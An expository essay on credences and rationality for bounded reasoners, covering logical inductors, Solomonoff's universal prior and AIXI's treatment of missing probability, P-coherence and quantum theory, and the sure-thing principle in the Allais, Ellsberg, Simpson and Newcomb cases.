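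Under Hacking's proposal, the law of total probability still applies in a restricted form. An agent must obey it for every partition that she knows to be a partition, provided she also knows that A is equivalent to "(A and B) or (A and not-B)". The builder knows both of these things about her steel, so she must still obey the law.

The proposal gives an agent no guidance about logical relationships that she suspects but hasn't proved. If she is nearly sure that two claims can't both be true, it still allows her to be certain of both, because she hasn't proved that they conflict. It also requires the least of agents who never check anything, since they know the fewest logical facts. A better standard would require an agent to notice patterns and learn from them, without requiring her to know every logical truth.

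### Credences as market prices

Garrabrant and his colleagues proposed such a standard. They consider a reasoner who revises her credences once a day. Each day, a proof-checker adds some theorems to a list. On day n, for example, the list might contain every theorem of arithmetic that has a proof of at most n characters. The reasoner then assigns every sentence a credence between 0 and 1, which is also the price at which she will buy or sell unit bets on it.

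A trader is a program that decides what to buy and sell based on the prices so far. Its running time on day n can grow no faster than some fixed power of n, such as n² or n³. A trader exploits the reasoner if its possible losses never exceed some fixed amount but its possible gains grow without limit. The possible gains and losses on a given day are found by valuing the trader's shares under every assignment of true and false to sentences that fits the theorems proved so far.

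Suppose the reasoner prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 0.5 every day, and a trader buys one share a day. If the proof-checker lists this theorem on day 10, the trader has risked at most 5 by then. From that day on, every share it buys for 0.5 is worth 1, so it gains 0.5 a day forever.

A trader can also profit from sentences that no one will ever prove or refute. Suppose the proof-checker lists "A or B" but never settles A or B individually. A trader who buys ten shares in A at 0.2 and ten in B at 0.3 spends 5, and the shares are worth at least 10 in every case still possible.

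A logical inductor is a reasoner whom no fast trading program can exploit. By this criterion, a reasoner is irrational only if some fast program can keep finding ways to profit from her, whereas under the standard Dutch book argument she is irrational if her credences expose her to any guaranteed loss, however hard it is to find.

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a computable logical inductor exists by showing how to build one. The basic idea is that the reasoner works out what a trader would do at each possible price, then announces prices at which the trader can't profit. If a trader buys shares of A whenever the price is below 0.4 and sells whenever it is above 0.4, the reasoner sets the price at 0.4 and the trader does nothing. If the trader would buy at any price, the reasoner sets the price at 1, and the trader can't gain because a share never pays more than 1.

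This works only if a trader's orders change continuously with the price. For example, a sentence might be true if and only if its own price is below 0.5. A trader that bought a share at every price below 0.5 and sold one at every other price would always profit. But a continuous trader must do neither at some price as it switches from buying to selling, and the reasoner can choose that price.

The algorithm combines the traders into a single "supertrader", adding more of them each day. It limits each trader's budget so that one trader's heavy losses can't cancel out another's gains. If any fast trader could exploit the reasoner, the supertrader could too, so the algorithm chooses prices that prevent the supertrader from doing so.

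### Coherence in the limit and in good time

The price of each sentence converges. If it kept swinging between 0.4 and 0.6, a trader could repeatedly buy at 0.4 and sell at 0.6. The limiting prices form a classical probability function. They are 1 for theorems and 0 for refutable sentences, and when two sentences exclude each other, the price of their disjunction is the sum of their prices. A logical inductor therefore satisfies the law of total probability exactly in the limit.

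Coherence in the limit is a weak guarantee by itself. A reasoner could assign probability 1 to each of two incompatible claims until someone refuted one of them, and still satisfy it. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore also prove results about how soon a logical inductor learns. They take a sequence of claims that a fast program can write down and examine the probability the inductor assigns to the nth claim on day n, which may be long before anyone can prove or refute it.

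For example, suppose a very slow program prints 0, 1 or 2 for every input. For each input n, exactly one of the claims "it prints 0", "it prints 1" and "it prints 2" is true. On day n, the reasoner prices these three claims, even though running the program might take her a million years. By the theorem, the sum of the three prices approaches 1 as n grows. If the sum were above 1.05 on infinitely many days, a trader could sell one share in each claim for a total of more than 1.05, wait until the proof-checker confirmed that exactly one was true, and pay out 1. It could then repeat this with a later input, so its possible losses would stay limited while its profits kept growing.

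The result extends to any linear relationship between claims, provided a fast program can list the cases where it holds. If exactly three of seven claims must be true, their prices will eventually sum to about 3, even while the reasoner doesn't know which three are true. The same theorem covers the additive step in the law of total probability. Given a sequence of pairs A and B, the price of A approaches the sum of the prices of "A and B" and "A and not-B". If conditional credences are defined by the ratio formula, the law then holds approximately.

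Logical inductors also learn statistical patterns, which Hacking's standard doesn't require. If no fast method can predict very late digits of pi, the probability a logical inductor assigns to "this digit is a 7" approaches 0.1 for later and later digits.

### How the law can fail on a given day

These results don't determine a logical inductor's prices on any particular day. Suppose that on day 23 it prices "A and B" at 0.4, "A and not-B" at 0.3 and A at 0.6. These are the builder's incoherent credences, and a trader can gain 0.1 from them whatever happens, as the bookmaker did. The criterion allows this because the gain is limited. A trader could exploit the reasoner only if such gaps kept recurring forever.

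Garrabrant and colleagues prove that you can change a logical inductor's prices on any finite number of days and it will still be a logical inductor. You could set every price to zero on day 23, for example.

Their own algorithm breaks the classical rules every day, even if nobody tampers with it. Each day it gives a price of zero to all but finitely many sentences, so for infinitely many claims B it prices both B and not-B at zero, when the two prices should sum to 1. It eventually reaches each of these claims, but infinitely many others always remain.

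This is a serious limitation for an agent who has to make a decision on day 23. The theorems don't give useful bounds on how long learning takes, and Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". It uses its resources inefficiently and doesn't prioritize the questions most worth working on.

A reasoner could also object that she has no reason to care about imaginary traders she will never meet, as the builder could about the bookmaker. Garrabrant and colleagues reply that the criterion is fruitful. They list seventeen properties that people have wanted in a reasoner uncertain about logic, and design their algorithm to satisfy only two of them, computability and a limited form of protection against Dutch books. The algorithm then turns out to satisfy ten more, including coherence in the limit and good calibration. This is decent evidence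 that the criterion captures something about good reasoning, but not that a reasoner who fails it is irrational.

At least one item on the list is impossible for any computable reasoner, even with unlimited time. Haim Gaifman proposed that a reasoner who checks more and more instances of a general claim, such as "every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes", should approach certainty in it if every instance holds. No computable procedure can guarantee this for all such claims and also be coherent in the limit, although both seem reasonable to ask of an ideal reasoner.

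### The universal prior and its missing probability

In 1964, Ray Solomonoff proposed a different model of an ideal reasoner, which predicts the next symbol in a sequence of 0s and 1s. His universal prior, M, gives each finite string x the probability that a general-purpose computer's output begins with x when fair coin tosses supply its program. Short programs are more likely to come up by chance than long ones, so M favours sequences with a simple explanation.

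M(x) can be larger than M(x0) + M(x1), where x0 and x1 are the string x followed by a 0 and a 1. A program that prints x and then continues must print a 0 or a 1 next, so it contributes to both M(x) and the sum. But some programs print x and then stop, or run forever without printing anything else, and these contribute only to M(x). Mathematicians call a function of this kind a semimeasure.

The programs that stop printing can't be excluded in practice, because no algorithm can tell in general which programs those are. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) compares several ways to interpret the missing probability. Suppose that, given the symbols so far, a semimeasure assigns probability 0.5 to the next symbol being 0 and 0.3 to its being 1. The missing probability is then 0.2.

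| Treatment of the missing 0.2 | Next symbol is 0 | Next symbol is 1 | Sequence ends |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Normalise it away | 0.625 | 0.375 | 0 |
| Chance that the sequence ends | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Ignorance | 0.5 to 0.7 | 0.3 to 0.5 | 0 |

Normalising means dividing both numbers by 0.8 so that they sum to 1. Solomonoff's own version does this at each step, which roughly amounts to ignoring programs that have stopped making predictions. If the missing 0.2 is instead the chance that the sequence ends, "0" and "1" are not a partition, and the law of total probability holds once we add ending as a third case. Wyeth and Hutter prove that every semimeasure corresponds in this way to exactly one ordinary probability function over finite and infinite sequences. If the missing 0.2 represents ignorance, the agent has a set of probability functions that divide the 0.2 between the two symbols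 in every possible way. Each function obeys the law, but the lower bounds of 0.5 and 0.3 don't sum to 1.

The choice matters more for an agent that acts. AIXI, a theoretical agent that Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000, uses an interactive version of the universal prior and chooses actions to maximise its total reward. In *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Jarryd Martin, Tom Everitt and Hutter argue that the missing probability is the agent's estimate of its own chance of dying. They prove that, for an agent that chooses actions by their value, the missing probability is equivalent to a chance of entering a state where the reward is zero forever.

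Wyeth and Hutter give an example in which normalising the missing probability away changes an agent's choice. At each step, the agent can take a safe action with a reward of 1, or a risky action that has a 1/2 chance of ending everything and otherwise gives a reward of 2. The first reward counts for 1/2, the second for 1/4, the third for 1/8 and so on. Always playing safe is then worth 1. Always taking the risk is worth only 2/3, because the agent is less and less likely to survive to collect later rewards. But an agent that normalised would take the risk, because it would expect a reward of 2 at every step, for a total of 2.

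An agent that treats the missing probability as ignorance and assumes the worst would also value the risky policy at 2/3, provided zero is the lowest possible reward. It would then assume zero reward from that point on, which is as bad as death. The two approaches give different results when rewards run from −1 to 0. Death still gives zero, which is now the best possible outcome, and Martin and his co-authors prove that a version of AIXI that knows its true environment will seek death. The cautious agent would instead assume a reward of −1 at every later step, so the missing probability would not attract it.

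One argument against treating missing probability as death by default is that subtracting 1 from every reward should not make an agent suicidal. Wyeth and Hutter also know of no strong argument that the missing probability tends to match an agent's real chance of dying. A program that stops printing may just be a poor model of a world that carries on. Normalising would redistribute the missing probability, but there seems to be no single correct way to do this, and no known way keeps the result as computable as the original. Treating it as ignorance seems the best default of the three, and Wyeth and Hutter find that this can also make expected utilities somewhat easier to compute. An agent with real evidence that it might die should represent that possibility explicitly.

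### Accepting only what you can check

Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2019), in *Computational Complexity and the Nature of Quantum Mechanics (Extended version)*, weaken coherence in a different way. Their agent, Alice, decides which gambles to accept. Each gamble pays or costs her an amount that depends on an unknown outcome. To check that the gambles she accepts can't add up to a sure loss, she has to work out whether a function is ever negative. If there are infinitely many outcomes, no algorithm can do this for every function. It becomes possible if all the gambles are polynomials of limited degree, but the problem is then NP-hard, and most computer scientists believe that no fast algorithm solves every case of such a problem.

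Benavoli and colleagues therefore require less of Alice. She must accept every gamble she can quickly certify as harmless and avoid any combination of gambles she can quickly certify as a sure loss. They call this P-coherence, after P, the class of problems a computer can solve in polynomial time.

One kind of certificate is a sum of squares. For example, a gamble that pays x² − 2x + 2 can't lose money because it equals (x − 1)² + 1, and squares are never negative. But some harmless gambles have no such certificate. A well-known example, due to the mathematician Theodore Motzkin, is

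x⁴y² + x²y⁴ − 3x²y² + 1.

This is never negative, because the average of x⁴y², x²y⁴ and 1 is always at least x²y². But it can't be written as a sum of squares, even with a constant added. Suppose x and y are unknown quantities within some limited range, and sums of squares are the only certificates Alice can check. She can agree to pay out the value of this polynomial plus 0.01. She is certain to lose at least 0.01, but she is still P-coherent because no certificate she can check proves the loss.

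By accepting this gamble, Alice acts as if the polynomial had an expected value of −0.01 or less. But the polynomial is never negative, so no classical probability function can give it a negative expected value. Benavoli and colleagues prove more generally that whenever a P-coherent agent accepts a sure loss she can't detect, no classical probability function matches her expectations. Functions that give some outcomes negative "probabilities" can match them, but Benavoli and colleagues regard these as a mathematical by-product with no meaning of their own.

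P-coherence is a more usable standard than logical induction because it applies at a single time and is quick to check, but it is a worse one for an agent who can learn from her losses. It lets Alice accept Motzkin's gamble every day for the rest of her life. If she were a logical inductor, she could not do this, because a trader can bet without first proving that the bet will make money. The trader could keep selling her the same gamble and profit as soon as the proof-checker caught up.

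### Is quantum theory a theory of limited reasoning?

Benavoli and colleagues argue that quantum theory is P-coherence applied to physical systems. They get quantum theory by relaxing coherence, whereas QBists add the Born rule to Dutch-book coherence.

For a single particle, the unknown outcome is represented by an arrow of length 1, and a gamble on it by a matrix, a square table of numbers. A fast test on the matrix shows whether the gamble can ever lose. With two particles, there are two unknown arrows and one larger matrix, and checking whether a gamble can lose for any pair of arrows is NP-hard in general. Any gamble that passes the fast test still can't lose, but some gambles that can't lose fail it.

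If Alice uses only this test, her expectations take the form of quantum states. Some of these states are entangled, meaning that no mixture of separate states for each particle can reproduce the correlations between the two. An entangled state gives a negative expected value to some gamble that can't lose for any pair of arrows, as Alice did with Motzkin's polynomial. Her lowest and highest expected values can therefore lie outside the classical limits. Benavoli and colleagues claim that this is the general form of Bell's inequalities, limits that classical correlations obey and quantum ones can exceed.

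In *Bernstein's socks and polynomial-time provable coherence* (2019), Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon report that P-coherence also produces entanglement outside quantum theory. Their example has two classical coins that always land the same way, but no common cause can explain the results within the model. This supports the claim that entanglement comes from limited computation, but it also shows that limited computation alone doesn't lead to quantum theory. To derive quantum theory, Benavoli and colleagues have to start with complex vectors and the matrices physicists already use for measurements, and choose one of many fast tests.

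Small systems are also a problem for this argument. An NP-hard problem becomes difficult as its size grows, but even two qubits can be entangled, and a computer can easily check whether a gamble on them is harmless. A defender would have to say that quantum theory uses the same test for systems of every size, even when a better one is available.

The hardest thing to explain is why experimental results match Alice's expectations. Her limited computing power might explain why those expectations are non-classical, but measurements on entangled particles exceed the classical bounds however powerful the experimenter's computer is. Benavoli and colleagues respond that the limit on computation is the physical part of their theory and is more fundamental than the rest of physics. If so, their theory is a hypothesis about particles, and it gives an agent who is merely short of time no reason to adopt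 Alice's expectations about anything else.

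## Do violations of the sure-thing principle count against classical credences?

An agent's choices are the main evidence about her credences, so critics of classical probability often argue from choices that seem inconsistent. Farhadi Mahalli and Pusuluk (2023), in *What is Quantum in Probabilistic Explanations of the Sure Thing Principle Violation?*, discuss the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each cooperate or defect. In their classical model, a player's probability of defecting when she doesn't know the other's move must be an average of her probability of defecting when she knows the other defected and her probability of defecting when she knows the other cooperated. People in experiments often break this rule, and Farhadi Mahalli and Pusuluk infer that classical probability can't fully describe how people decide.

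A violation of the sure-thing principle does not by itself show that an agent's credences are non-classical. She may violate it because of her attitude to risk, because she has no exact credences, or because her act would affect the event in question. Of these, only the lack of exact credences conflicts with the classical view. In this section, preferences are coherent if they satisfy a stated set of axioms.

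### Axiom P2 and the informal principle

Savage's formal theory treats an act as a list of outcomes, one for each state of the world. Write fEh for the act that has f's outcomes if the event E occurs and h's outcomes if it doesn't. Axiom P2 says that for all acts f, g, h and h′ and every event E,

fEh is at least as good as gEh if and only if fEh′ is at least as good as gEh′.

Under the sure-thing principle, if two acts have the same outcomes whenever E fails, an agent's preference between them can't depend on what those shared outcomes are. If she prefers the first act when both would pay 10 if E fails, she must still prefer it when both would pay nothing if E fails.

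P2 doesn't mention learning, but Baccelli and Hartmann prove that, for an agent with a consistent ranking of acts, it is equivalent to a rule much like the businessman's reasoning. Suppose he would rather buy than not buy if his decision mattered only under a Republican, meaning that both options had the same outcome under a Democrat. Suppose he would also rather buy if it mattered only under a Democrat. The argument uses a mixed act, which has the outcome of not buying under a Republican and of buying under a Democrat.

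1. Buying and the mixed act differ only under a Republican. By P2, their shared outcome under a Democrat doesn't matter, so he prefers buying to the mixed act.
2. The mixed act and not buying differ only under a Democrat, so by P2 he prefers the mixed act to not buying.
3. His ranking is transitive, so he prefers buying to not buying.

Someone who ranks acts only by their worst possible outcome can follow the informal principle and still violate P2. Suppose f pays 1 and g pays 2 if E occurs. If both pay nothing when E does not occur, both have a worst outcome of zero, so she is indifferent. If both instead pay 3 when E does not occur, the worst outcome is 1 for f and 2 for g, so she prefers g. This change in preference violates P2, although she reasons from the separate cases just as the businessman did.

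### What P2 does in Savage's theorem

Savage's theorem uses six axioms, which Kopylov (2003), in *Subjective Probabilities on “Small” Domains*, restates:

- P1: the agent can compare any two acts, and her ranking is transitive.
- P2: outcomes that two acts share don't affect her preference between them.
- P3: she ranks outcomes in the same order whichever event they depend on, unless she regards the event as virtually impossible.
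- P4: if she would rather bet on A than on B for one prize, she would rather bet on A for any other prize.
- P5: she isn't indifferent between all outcomes.
- P6: if she prefers one act to another, she can divide the world into finitely many events so small that changing either act's outcome on any one of them wouldn't reverse her preference.

An agent satisfies all six if and only if she ranks acts by expected utility, using a utility function and a single probability function under which any event can be divided in any proportion. Her preferences determine the probabilities completely and the utilities except for the choice of zero and unit.

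The probabilities come from the agent's preferences between bets on different events, and P4 ensures that these preferences don't depend on the size of the prize. P2 makes the comparison additive. Let C be an event that excludes both A and B, so that bets on A and B both lose if C occurs. P2 requires her preference to stay the same if both bets instead win when C occurs. So if she prefers a bet on A to a bet on B, she must also prefer a bet on "A or C" to a bet on "B or C".

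P6 lets us turn these comparisons into numbers. Roughly, if she would rather bet on A than on 716 of the 1,024 possible sequences of ten fair coin tosses, but would rather bet on 717 of them than on A, her credence in A is about 0.7.

P2 also constrains how an agent values acts. Under P2, outcomes that two acts share can't affect her preference between them, so the value of an act is a sum of contributions from separate events, as expected utility requires. A violation of P2 might therefore show that her credences are not additive, or only that she doesn't value acts by adding up these contributions.

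### The Allais choices

The economist Maurice Allais published the best-known challenge to expected utility in 1953. Ahmed, in *Lara Buchak's Risk and Rationality*, sets it out as a draw of one number from 1 to 100. With prizes in dollars, the options are:

| Option | Number 1 | Numbers 2–11 | Numbers 12–100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 million | 1 million | 1 million |
| 2 | Nothing | 5 million | 1 million |
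| 3 | 1 million | 1 million | Nothing |
| 4 | Nothing | 5 million | Nothing |

Most people prefer option 1 to option 2, and option 4 to option 3. The two pairs differ only in the shared outcome on numbers 12 to 100, so these preferences violate P2. No utilities can fit them either, because preferring option 1 means that 0.11 × u(1 million) is greater than 0.10 × u(5 million) + 0.01 × u(nothing), and preferring option 4 means the reverse.

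Option 1 is better than option 2 on ticket 1 and worse on tickets 2 to 11. Baccelli and Hartmann show that P2 covers conflicts like this and P3 doesn't. P2 requires the agent to settle the conflict the same way whatever happens outside the event. Savage admitted that he had made the Allais choices himself at first. After laying the options out as numbered tickets, he decided he had made a mistake and changed his preference between the second pair.

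### Buchak's risk-weighted utility

The philosopher Lara Buchak thinks that the Allais choices can be rational. *Precis of Risk and Rationality* (Buchak 2017) summarises her theory, in which a rational decision depends on utilities, probabilities and an attitude to risk. To evaluate an act, the agent starts with the utility of its worst outcome. She then adds each possible improvement, weighted by a function r of her probability of doing at least that well. If r(p) = p, this is ordinary expected utility. If r(p) = p², she gives less weight to improvements that she might not get.

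Let the utilities of nothing, 1 million and 5 million be 0, 1 and 1.5. With r(p) = p², the four options are worth:

- option 1: 1
- option 2: 0.99² × 1 + 0.10² × 0.5 = 0.985
- option 3: 0.11² × 1 = 0.0121
- option 4: 0.10² × 1.5 = 0.015

This agent makes the Allais choices, options 1 and 4. An expected-utility maximiser with the same utilities would value the options at 1, 1.04, 0.11 and 0.15, and would choose options 2 and 4. The agent differs because of how it weights the chance of getting at least a million. Raising that chance from 0.99 to 1 adds 0.0199 to the weight, but raising it from 0.10 to 0.11 adds only 0.0021. The chance of 5 million adds 0.005 in both pairs, which is less than 0.0199 but more than 0.0021.

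Her credences are classical throughout. She gives each number a credence of 0.01, and these credences obey the law of total probability. The squares are weights she uses in deciding, so someone who mistook them for credences would wrongly conclude that her beliefs weren't additive.

This affects the argument for sets of probabilities, which relied on the gap between an agent's buying and selling prices. Suppose Buchak's agent values each unit of money equally. With r(p) = p², she will pay at most 0.25 for a unit bet on a fair coin landing heads. If she sells the bet at a price q, her worst outcome is q − 1, and she has a 0.5 chance of doing better by 1, which she weights at 0.25. She will therefore sell only if q − 1 + 0.25 is at least zero, so her lowest selling price is 0.75, although her credence in heads is exactly 0.5. The builder's prices of 0.5 and 0.7 could also come from an exact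 credence of 0.6, if r(0.6) = 0.5 and r(0.4) = 0.3. We therefore can't tell from the gap alone whether the builder has imprecise credences or is wary of risk.

A review of Buchak's book *Risk and Rationality* lists three responses to the Allais choices: reject expected utility, as Buchak does, call the choices irrational, or describe the outcomes differently. On the third response, winning nothing might be worse under option 2 than under option 4, because the agent would regret having given up a certain million. Then the table leaves out part of what she cares about, and her choices needn't violate P2. With the utilities above, winning nothing under option 2 would have to be worth less than −4 to make option 1 better than option 2, so the regret would have to be more than four times as bad as a million is good. Less regret would be enough if 5 million were worth only slightly more than 1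 million. But if we can always redescribe the outcomes, P2 never rules anything out.

Critics of Buchak's theory have modelled the uncertainty around any real prize by replacing each outcome with a bell curve of possible outcomes, and found that the theory then no longer yields the Allais choices. This dispute is about how to value risky acts, and all three responses leave the agent's credences classical.

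### Classical credences without P2

If the Allais choices are rational, Savage's theorem can't show that every rational agent has classical credences, because it assumes the sure-thing principle (P2). In *A More Robust Definition of Subjective Probability* (1992), Machina and Schmeidler derived classical credences from preferences without assuming expected utility. They replaced P2 and P4 with one axiom, which Kopylov labels P4*.

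Suppose two events, A and B, can't both occur, and one of two prizes is better than the other. One act gives the better prize on A and the worse prize on B, another act swaps them, and both acts have the same outcomes everywhere else. Under P4*, the agent's preference between the two acts can't depend on which prizes we use or on what the shared outcomes are. The swap changes only her chance of getting the better prize, so her preference should reveal which event she finds more probable, whatever her attitude to risk.

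P2 and P4 together imply P4*, but P4* doesn't imply P2 if there are at least three possible outcomes. In the Allais choices, for example, moving from option 1 to option 2 replaces 1 million with nothing on number 1 and with 5 million on numbers 2 to 11. This isn't a swap of two prizes, so P4* doesn't apply.

According to the theorem, an agent satisfies P1, P3, P4*, P5 and P6 if and only if she decides in two stages. She first uses a single probability function to work out how likely each act is to lead to each outcome. She then ranks these lists of chances in a way that always favours a better chance of better outcomes and has no sudden jumps. Expected utility gives one such ranking, and Buchak's agent uses another. Machina and Schmeidler later argue, in *Bayes Without Bernoulli* (1994), that "Bayesian rationality" consists in assigning, combining and updating probabilities correctly, and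 doesn't require maximising expected utility. The choice-based argument for classical credences can therefore survive even if the Allais choices are rational.

The theorem shows that classical credences fit such an agent's choices, but imprecise credences might fit them too. Buchak's agent makes exactly the same choices as one who uses the maxmin rule with the set of all probability functions that give each event at least the square of its ordinary probability. For option 2, the worst function in that set gives number 1 a probability of 0.0199 and numbers 2 to 11 a combined probability of 0.01, and the expected utility is again 0.985. So choices alone can't refute the claim that the Allais chooser has imprecise credences. But that function gives number 1 almost twice its known chance, and we have no reason to think that the chooser takes it seriously.

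### Ambiguity

The usual choices in Ellsberg's urn violate P4* as well as P2. In the first pair of bets, one pays on red, the other pays on black, and both lose on yellow. The second pair is the same except that both bets win on yellow, and the preference between red and black reverses. No attitude to risk can explain this reversal in someone who prefers a better chance of winning, so here the violation does count against a single credence function.

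These choices are also harder to dismiss as careless. In a report that Kopylov quotes, Ellsberg says that some of his colleagues, such as the economist Paul Samuelson, followed the axioms or said that they would. Others violated them cheerfully, and others "sadly but persistently". Savage, who had corrected his Allais choices, was in this last group when Ellsberg last tested him. This suggests that people are more likely to stand by their Ellsberg choices than their Allais choices after reflection, but it doesn't prove that the Ellsberg choices are rational.

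Violations of the sure-thing principle may count against classical credences for only some events. Kopylov calls an event "risky" if the agent assigns it a probability. Suppose versions of Savage's axioms hold for acts that depend only on risky events. Kopylov proves that the agent then has a unique probability function for risky events and ranks those acts by expected utility. The agent's other choices can follow any pattern.

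The risky events needn't be closed under "and", as Kopylov illustrates with an urn of 100 balls, each of which is blue, green, red or yellow. The agent knows only that 60 are blue or green and that 60 are blue or yellow. She can have a credence of 0.6 in "blue or green" and in "blue or yellow", but the number of blue balls could be anything from 20 to 60. To calculate her credence in "blue or yellow" using the partition "blue or green" and "red or yellow", we would need her credences in blue and in yellow, and she has neither. She doesn't violate the law of total probability, because she lacks the credences it would relate.

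### Acts that change the odds

In Savage's formal theory, whether an event occurs can't depend on which act the agent chooses. The informal principle has no such protection, and it can mislead a perfectly classical agent. Suppose 200 patients decide for themselves whether to take a drug, and these numbers recover:

| Patients | Took the drug | Didn't take it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Men | 48 of 80 (60%) | 14 of 20 (70%) |
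| Women | 4 of 20 (20%) | 24 of 80 (30%) |
| Everyone | 52 of 100 (52%) | 38 of 100 (38%) |

Those who took the drug recovered less often than those who didn't among both men and women, but more often overall. This reversal, known as Simpson's paradox, is consistent with the law of total probability. The overall recovery rate was 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.52 with the drug and 0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.38 without it. The drug group did better overall because 80% of its members were men, compared with 20% of the other group, and men recovered more often with or without the drug.

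In 1972 the mathematician Colin Blyth turned data of this kind into a game, which Pearl describes. You choose whether to bet on someone who took the drug or someone who didn't, then draw records at random until you find such a person, and bet that they recovered. If you knew that the record would be a man's, you would choose a non-taker, whose chance of recovery is 70 per cent, compared with 60 for a taker. You would also choose a non-taker if you knew that it would be a woman's. But if you don't know the person's sex, you should choose a taker, whose chance of recovery is 52 per cent, compared with 38 for a non-taker.

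Blyth recalled in 2015 that the game had worried Savage at first, but that Savage later denied it was a counterexample. Pearl insists that it is one, and he is right about the informal principle. The game doesn't violate P2, however, because whether the record is a man's depends on the option chosen. The probability that it is a man's is 80 per cent if one chooses a taker and 20 per cent if one chooses a non-taker.

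Pearl's causal version of the principle states what is missing. Let f and g be two acts and B an event such that

P(B | do(f)) = P(B | do(g)),

where P(B | do(f)) is the probability that B would have if the agent did f. If she prefers f to g knowing that B occurred, and also knowing that it didn't, she should prefer f without knowing. The condition guarantees the equal weights that the expected-utility proof of the principle needs.

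A doctor whose patient's sex is missing from the records can therefore use the principle, since giving someone a drug doesn't change their sex. If the patient is equally likely to be a man or a woman, and the percentages for each sex reflect the drug's effect, the chance of recovery is 40 per cent with the drug and 50 per cent without it, so the doctor should withhold it.

The same numbers could also come from a trial in which researchers assign the drug at random and the two rows are patients whose blood pressure is low or high a week later. In this trial, the drug causes more patients to have low blood pressure, so the principle doesn't apply, and the drug raises the overall chance of recovery from 38 to 52 per cent. The table is the same in both cases, so the doctor needs a causal assumption as well as the probabilities in it to decide what to do.

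An act can even improve the average in both groups without changing anyone's outcome. Pearl's example is better detection of an illness. Suppose three people count as healthy and will live to 80, 80 and 70, and a fourth counts as ill and will live to 50. A better test reclassifies the person who will live to 70 as ill. Average lifespan rises from about 77 to 80 among the healthy and from 50 to 60 among the ill, but nobody lives any longer.

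Zaffalon and Miranda (2021), in *The Sure Thing*, agree that the principle isn't a logical one. In causal settings, they derive it from their own coherence axioms and a condition of causal independence. In non-causal settings, they find that it coincides with conglomerability, which can fail for infinite partitions. The agent with the coin and the number-printing machine would pay 0.9 for a unit bet on heads after seeing any number, but not before seeing one.

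### Jeffrey and Newcomb's problem

Jeffrey's requirement that the event be probabilistically independent of the act fits his evidential decision theory, which treats acts as events and weights outcomes by their probability given the act. Causal decision theory weights outcomes by the probability that the act would bring them about. Allan Gibbard and William Harper distinguished causal from probabilistic independence in the 1970s.

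The two theories give different advice in Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick published in 1969. A transparent box holds 1,000 dollars, and an opaque box holds either a million dollars or nothing. You may take both boxes or only the opaque one. A predictor who is right 99 per cent of the time has already made her prediction. She put the million in the opaque box if she predicted you would take only that box, and left it empty otherwise.

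If the opaque box is full, taking both boxes gains you an extra 1,000 dollars. If it is empty, taking both also gains you an extra 1,000. A causal decision theorist points out that your choice can't change the contents, so the sure-thing principle applies and you should take both. An evidential decision theorist uses different weights for each act:

- taking only the opaque box: 0.99 × 1,000,000 = 990,000
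- taking both: 0.01 × 1,001,000 + 0.99 × 1,000 = 11,000

On this view, the principle doesn't apply, because the contents of the box are not probabilistically independent of your choice, and you should take only the opaque box.

Evidential decision theory need not recommend the drug in the first version of the medical example, even though people who take it recover more often. A patient usually knows whether he is a man, and given that he is, taking the drug is evidence of a worse outcome, so evidential and causal decision theory both advise against it. Newcomb's problem is harder because you have no comparable information that would break the link between your choice and the prediction.

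Both theorists can have the same classical credences, including the same credence that the box is full given each choice. They disagree about which of those credences should guide the decision. If an agent takes only the opaque box, we learn something about her decision theory but get no reason to doubt that her credences obey the law of total probability.

### Tracing a violation to its source

When an agent violates the sure-thing principle, an observer can offer her further choices to find out why.

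1. Test whether she thinks that her act affects the event or is evidence about it. Offer her a bet on the event that is called off unless she chooses f, and another that is called off unless she chooses g. If she values the two bets differently, the violation may come from this dependence. To remove any causal influence, draw a ticket and seal it in an envelope before she chooses, and let the payments depend only on the ticket. Blyth's reversal can't arise in this setup.
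2. Repeat the choices with events whose chances she knows, such as the draw of a numbered ticket. If she still violates P2, her attitude to risk, or an outcome that the observer has described badly, is enough to explain it.
3. Swap two prizes between two events, then change the prizes and the shared outcomes elsewhere. If her preference reverses, she violates P4*, and no single probability function fits her choices, provided that she always prefers a better chance of a better prize.

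P2 is a poor substitute for the third test. Kopylov describes two preference-based definitions of risky events. Jiankang Zhang's relies on a form of P2, so it classifies "a number from 12 to 100" as ambiguous for someone who makes the Allais choices, even though she knows that its chance is 0.89. The definition by Larry Epstein and Zhang uses the Machina–Schmeidler axiom, which the Allais choices don't violate.

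P2 is more useful if the agent follows expected utility whenever she knows the chances. Denti and Pomatto (2024), in *On the events satisfying the sure-thing principle*, show that, under some further conditions, the set of events for which such an agent satisfies P2 is closed under "and", "or" and "not". An observer who finds that P2 holds for two events can infer that it holds for every such combination of them. If P2 fails for an event, the agent's attitude to known risks cannot explain the failure, so the event is a good candidate for ambiguity.

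A failed swap may only show that the agent suspects someone has rigged the urn against whichever bet she takes. The observer can reduce this suspicion by filling and sealing the urn before anyone chooses the winning colours. If her preference still reverses, and keeps reversing when she repeats the choices, the best explanation is that she has no single credence in black.

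## Do human experiments show violations of the law of total probability?

Researchers who say that people violate the law of total probability usually cite two experiments that the psychologists Amos Tversky and Eldar Shafir published in 1992. Both experiments recorded people's choices without asking for their credences. The results are some evidence that people violate the sure-thing principle, but they don't show that anyone violates the law of total probability. Better evidence of such violations comes from experiments in which people judge probabilities.

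### The gamble and the Prisoner's Dilemma

Tversky and Shafir (1992), in *The Disjunction Effect in Choice Under Uncertainty*, asked people to imagine that they had just played a gamble with a 50 per cent chance of winning $200 and a 50 per cent chance of losing $100, and then asked whether they would play it again. 69 per cent of those who read that they had won the first gamble said yes, and 57 per cent of those who read that they had lost said yes. Only 38 per cent said yes when they would not learn the result until after deciding.

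Those three figures come from three separate groups. In another version, 98 people answered all three questions, and 30 of them violated the sure-thing principle. Of these, 26 would gamble again after a win and after a loss but not when they didn't know the outcome, and 4 showed the opposite pattern.

Tversky and Shafir suggest that people look for a reason to accept a gamble. Someone might have one reason to gamble after a win and a different reason after a loss, but no clear reason when she doesn't know which has happened. They also found that people satisfy the sure-thing principle once they realize what they would prefer given each outcome. This matters for Savage's view of such cases because it suggests that the violations are slips people correct rather than preferences they stand by.

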